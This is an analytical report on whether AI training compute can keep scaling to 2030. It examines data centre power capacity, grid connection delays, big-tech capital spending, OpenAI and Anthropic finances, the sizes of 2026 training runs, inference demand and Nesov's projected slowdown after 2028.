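Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first on 6 November, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. A later update ranks SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With cooling and other overheads, Colossus 2 would need about 1.7 gigawatts. In the 2024 model, a single campus would supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the largest site passed the low end of that range more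 than three years early.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That estimate rests on only ten data points, and when the researchers varied these within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Growth still appears to have accelerated, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months.

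The record for power at one site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power by 2.3 suggests that computing power per watt has improved by about 43% a year. The 2024 model's assumption of a fourfold efficiency gain by 2030 has held up well, since it required only 26% a year. The 43% rate is also within the 33% to 52% that EPRI later assumed.

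In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should follow with 3.7 million at the start of 2028, which would bring computing capacity roughly back to its trend.

Plans for power fall further behind the trend. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, when doubling every ten months from Colossus 2 would give about 4,000 megawatts. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, so bigger ones may still appear. On the other hand, the announced capacity hasn't been built yet, and the researchers think new sites are more likely to open late than early. Estimates of existing sites are also approximate. Many come from counting cooling equipment in satellite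 images, and about 80% should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Fairwater Wisconsin would have about 2.7 GW, including power for cooling. That is less than half of the 6 GW needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run, so the run would have to be split across several sites of this size.

The national total looks better for scaling than the size of any one campus, and developers have so far found electricity faster than assumed in the 2024 model. In that model, 30 GW was available for AI in the United States in 2030. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. Some of those sites are in other countries, but the list is also incomplete. In September, when it had 86 sites, it covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power.

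### Generating electricity and delivering it

Continued AI scaling depends on power stations and the grid that connects them to data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, projects that data centres could use up to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, compared with 1.9% in 2018. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites this projection and an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown only 2% a year.

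Data centres can grow faster than the grid for now because they started small. They took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so growing by 19% in a year takes about another 1% of the grid's capacity, or half of what the grid adds. If they kept growing at that rate, they would take nearly all of the new capacity by 2029.

In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't deliver it to them. Before a new plant or data centre connects, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power and whether the lines need upgrading. These studies are backlogged, and the median power plant's wait to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Operators work through requests in order of arrival, so an important project can wait behind a trivial one. A plant that joined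 the queue in December 2026 and waited 55 months would connect in July 2031. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less.

Gillett's evidence supports the claim that power will be delayed more strongly than the claim that it will be abundant. The 55-month wait applies to power plants, so the backlog delays new generation as well as the delivery of power. If data centres take nearly all new capacity by 2029, better use of existing plants won't be enough for long.

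Besides a grid connection, a data centre needs transformers to step the voltage down and electricians to install them. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports shortages of equipment and skilled labour that threaten even large technology companies' projects. Utilities are also out of practice at expanding supply, because demand barely grew for about 25 years. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to overrun their one- to two-year schedules. Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online. Neither forecast is broken down by project, but a developer with one very large site at stake will probably spend heavily to keep it on schedule.

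Local opposition has grown quickly. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already object, so these places aren't a random sample. But a survey that summer found that 61% of US adults opposed new data centres in their area. Electricity bills are one reason. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Across the four grids in the study, data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

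### Ways round the grid

The most direct way to avoid the wait for a grid connection is to generate power on site, usually from gas. xAI ran its first Colossus cluster, which used 280 megawatts in 2025, partly on mobile generators because the local grid was too weak, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* page. Some states now require data centres to bring their own power. Howden calculated that for data centres to stay at 5% of grid capacity through 2030, they would need to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from off-grid sources, which it considers unlikely. On-site plants also need gas turbines, so data centres that avoid the wait for the grid have to wait for manufacturers to fill their turbine orders instead.

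Flexible demand needs less new equipment. A grid must meet the highest demand of the year, so it has spare capacity in most other hours. A data centre that agrees to cut its use during the peaks, or to run on its own generators for a few hours, can use that capacity without waiting for new power stations. Martucci reports that developers are becoming more willing to do this. Gillett complains that the rules for connecting to the grid give developers little credit for such flexibility.

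Neither method makes a single campus large enough for a 2e29 run, so developers would also have to spread training over several sites. This workaround affects the size of the largest run more than the others do, and it has the weakest record. Epoch AI describes it as uncommon, and developers have shown it working only on runs smaller than the largest. If it fails at full scale, the largest run will be limited to what fits on a single campus. With the chips and run length that the 2024 model assumed for 2030, Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.7 GW would support about 9e28 FLOP, a little under half of the projected run.

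## What spending and actual training runs show

The *International AI Safety Report* named capital as a possible bottleneck in January 2025 but did not estimate how much money developers could raise. Almost two years of spending since then partly shows how much they can raise. The training runs from that period show that little of the money went into making the largest runs larger.

### Who pays for the chips

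Most of the money comes from a few large technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had about $410 billion of capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports planned spending of about $220 billion by Amazon, up to $205 billion by Alphabet, about $170 billion by Microsoft and up to $145 billion by Meta. These plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. Some of the money goes toward future data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so not all of it buys computing power now.

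Epoch AI estimated that the cluster for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, slightly less than Amazon plans to invest this year. A single company could therefore already pay for such a cluster if it were willing to put a year's investment into it.

Further growth will depend more on outside investors. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. These four companies and Oracle have promised to spend the $3 trillion in future, though it includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and already takes most of the operating profits of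 the companies leading the build-out.

### Revenue against compute bills

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from these companies, so the investment pays off only if they and other customers keep paying. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, as Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number*. The total mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

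Compute spending has grown nearly as quickly. Anthropic's has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In the table below, Anthropic's revenue and loss come from its stock market filing, as reported in Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026), and OpenAI's come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

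| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Compute spending | nearly $10 billion in the quarter | about $50 billion for the year |
| Loss, third quarter of 2026 | $23.3 billion (net) | $10.9 billion (adjusted operating) |

The two losses aren't comparable, because much of Anthropic's net loss is probably accounting charges and not the cost of running the business. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss mainly to computing costs, but a $23.3 billion loss on $17 billion of revenue implies more than $40 billion of costs, and compute was only a quarter of that. Anthropic's net loss in the same quarter of 2025, $12.1 billion, was also larger than the $9.7 billion that Epoch AI gives as its expenses for the whole year. Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's revenue comfortably exceeds its compute bill.

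People draw opposite conclusions from figures like these. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* that money won't be what derails AI. In *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) describes growing fear and exasperation among lenders, and Ma (2026) asks in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether there is enough capital for everyone's plans.

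The pessimists' best evidence is in Anthropic's own filing. The company's spending obligations run for years, but its customers mostly pay by use and can leave. It expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, around one and a half times its current annualised revenue. Anthropic could also lose some of its supply. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of compute arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that can be terminated.

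Revenue growth may also be slowing. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). You and Bye had considered this possibility in August. Coding agents may have caused a burst of growth that will fade, as the burst after ChatGPT did, or each new level of ability may open a new market. Two flat months at one company aren't enough to show which is right, particularly when its main rival has been growing faster.

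### Borrowing against future rent

The most detailed evidence for the optimists is Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance Anthropic's data centres. Anthropic announced the data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and lenders supplied much of the money before revenue jumped in 2026.

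Anthropic agreed to lease more than 1 GW of Google's AI systems for five years. A company created for this deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the systems and repays the debt from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can recover money by selling the systems, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion lacks Broadcom's backing, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion finances the buildings at five sites, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

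Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, because some investors lent directly against Anthropic's promise to pay and asked for only a few percentage points more interest. But the lenders' protection is weaker than it looks, because a fall in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's ability to pay rent, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's income at the same time. The sums are also about to grow, since Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of capacity by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, the equipment alone would cost close to $700 billion.

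### The 2026 milestone

Fourfold annual growth in training compute was expected to lead to a run of about 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e27 FLOP, by the end of 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

The trend held until Grok 4. The record for training compute rose 25-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Grok 4's in July 2025, or almost exactly fourfold a year. Another year at that rate would have produced a 2e27 FLOP run in July 2026.

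Someone may have trained a model at the milestone of about 2e27 FLOP without saying so, since the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic made an exception on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP. These include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The limit of 1e26 FLOP is about five times GPT-4's compute and a twentieth of the milestone. It covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward after pre-training) as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

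Some training runs may have been larger. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028* and estimates the size of training runs from hardware and prices, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 1e26. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 is 3e26. Anthropic has delayed a larger pre-training run to January 2027. Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5e27, so even this run would fall short of 2e27. These figures are guesses, and Nesov has just had to lower several earlier ones.

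So Anthropic almost certainly could not have reached the milestone in 2026. It is unknown whether OpenAI or Google could have, and there is no public evidence that either did.

### Why the runs stayed smaller

An outright lack of chips doesn't explain the shortfall. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that training achieves 40% of a chip's peak speed. At that rate, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Colossus 2 would finish a 2e27 run in just under six weeks. Colossus 2 only recently grew to that size, so a run there might have come too late. But OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across its sites at the end of 2025, and a 2e27 run would have used about a tenth of those chips' annual computing capacity.

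Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This explains how a small run can produce a leading model. But better algorithms make large runs more productive too, so developers who kept their runs small must also have had a better use for the chips.

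Research is one such use, and a rough calculation suggests it is a large one. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged around 0.9 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, that fleet could perform 1.1e28 FLOP in the year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which at OpenAI's price would buy about 3e27 FLOP, or 30 times the compute needed to train a 1e26 FLOP model. The true figure is probably lower, since experiments use chips less efficiently than a large run does. Even so, the final runs behind the released models seem to account for a small part of the training budget, and the rest would go to experiments, failed attempts and models that Anthropic never released.

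Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by 37% even with no more researchers, which is a reason to spend compute on experiments. The exponents are assumptions, so the formula illustrates this incentive but doesn't measure it.

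Caution has also affected the pace of training. Anthropic lists the delay of its January run among the voluntary steps it is taking to slow frontier development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits for their models and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such limits could hold back training runs even when developers have the chips and money for them.

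The evidence suggests that Anthropic found better uses for its chips than a record-sized run. Chips are scarce in the sense that using them for one purpose leaves fewer for others.

### Competition from inference

Serving customers is the use of computing power that brings in money immediately. A larger model costs more each time someone uses it, so developers often train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal if training were the only cost.

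Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a given model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, and demand about tenfold.

Epoch AI's supply estimate starts with a hypothetical case in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with public weights. For each request, the model first reads the whole input at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which mainly takes memory bandwidth because the chips must fetch the model's parameters again for each step. Epoch calculated how long each stage takes and corrected the result with 111 real tests of a sister model. It found that the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs, which are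 common when AI agents write software. The chips' total arithmetic speed grows 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower-growing of the two limits how fast token output can grow.

The demand estimate is much cruder. Token use had grown about tenfold in a year, according to both Google's count of the tokens it processes and an industry-wide estimate by the research firm Exponential View. To check the level of demand, Epoch AI assumed that every programmer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple do. That gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, which the chips could easily serve for short requests but perhaps not for long ones.

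The two growth rates measure different things, because the supply figure holds the model fixed while the demand figure counts tokens from models of every size. A small model can produce many more tokens on the same chips, so some of the tenfold growth may come from a shift to cheaper models. Supply has also grown faster since then. In November, Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents' requests had grown 4.6-fold, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

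Prices are firmer evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic cut customers' usage limits at busy times. It also bought $5 billion of short-term compute in one quarter, at higher prices than in its long-term contracts, because demand had exceeded supply. When a developer is turning customers away, using chips for a large training run means giving up the revenue they could have earned. Inference therefore leaves fewer chips for training now, but its revenue helps buy more for later runs.

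### A growing share of the world's chips

Developers' use of chips has so far grown faster than the supply because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips were still waiting to be installed. Including the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half.

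OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the installed stock grows at that rate too, a developer growing fourfold raises its share by 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6 times, each year:

| Years from now | Developer's compute | World's compute | Developer's share |
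|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 16 | 6.3 | 26% |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 41% |
| 4 | 256 | 39 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 98 | 105% |

The fifth year is impossible because the developer's share would exceed 100%. Two developers that each start at 10% would reach the limit sooner, since together they would hold 82% after three years. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was 10% to 15% and Anthropic's was somewhat smaller, so this pace could last until about 2028.

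After that, Epoch AI calculates, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even annual doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 6.5% of current world economic output.

A single training run could still grow faster than its developer's fleet of chips by using a larger share of it. But that would leave a smaller share for research and inference, and developers have recently been shifting chips toward those uses instead.

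### Nesov's slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) reaches a similar date from the cost of training systems. The computing power of the largest system grew 160-fold, or about 3.55-fold a year, from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to the one OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas. Compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest has to come from bigger budgets. The largest systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If that trend continued, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

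This weakens the 2030 projection less than it seems to. Nesov's $140 billion system could train a 5e28 FLOP model in 2028. A system with the same budget in 2030 could train a model of about 1e29 FLOP, half the size of the run that the 2025 safety report described as likely feasible. The full 2e29 FLOP run would cost about $290 billion at Nesov's prices. The $770 billion system costs more because it would be about three times as powerful as that run requires.

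One commenter on the essay argued that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink when budgets stopped growing, making data centres with its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that this could happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter started from chip production instead of money, and expected output to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. A third point was that AI progress might not slow visibly until 2031 or 2032, even if compute growth slowed in 2029, because better algorithms come partly from experiments on existing chips.

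The size of the largest run in 2030 depends far more on when budgets stop rising than on whether annual growth is 1.4-fold or 1.56-fold, which only changes the result from 1e29 to 1.2e29. If spending on the largest system had peaked in 2026 at Abilene's level, which Nesov thought sufficient for a 4e27 run, the same 1.4-fold growth would bring the largest run of 2030 to only 1.5e28.
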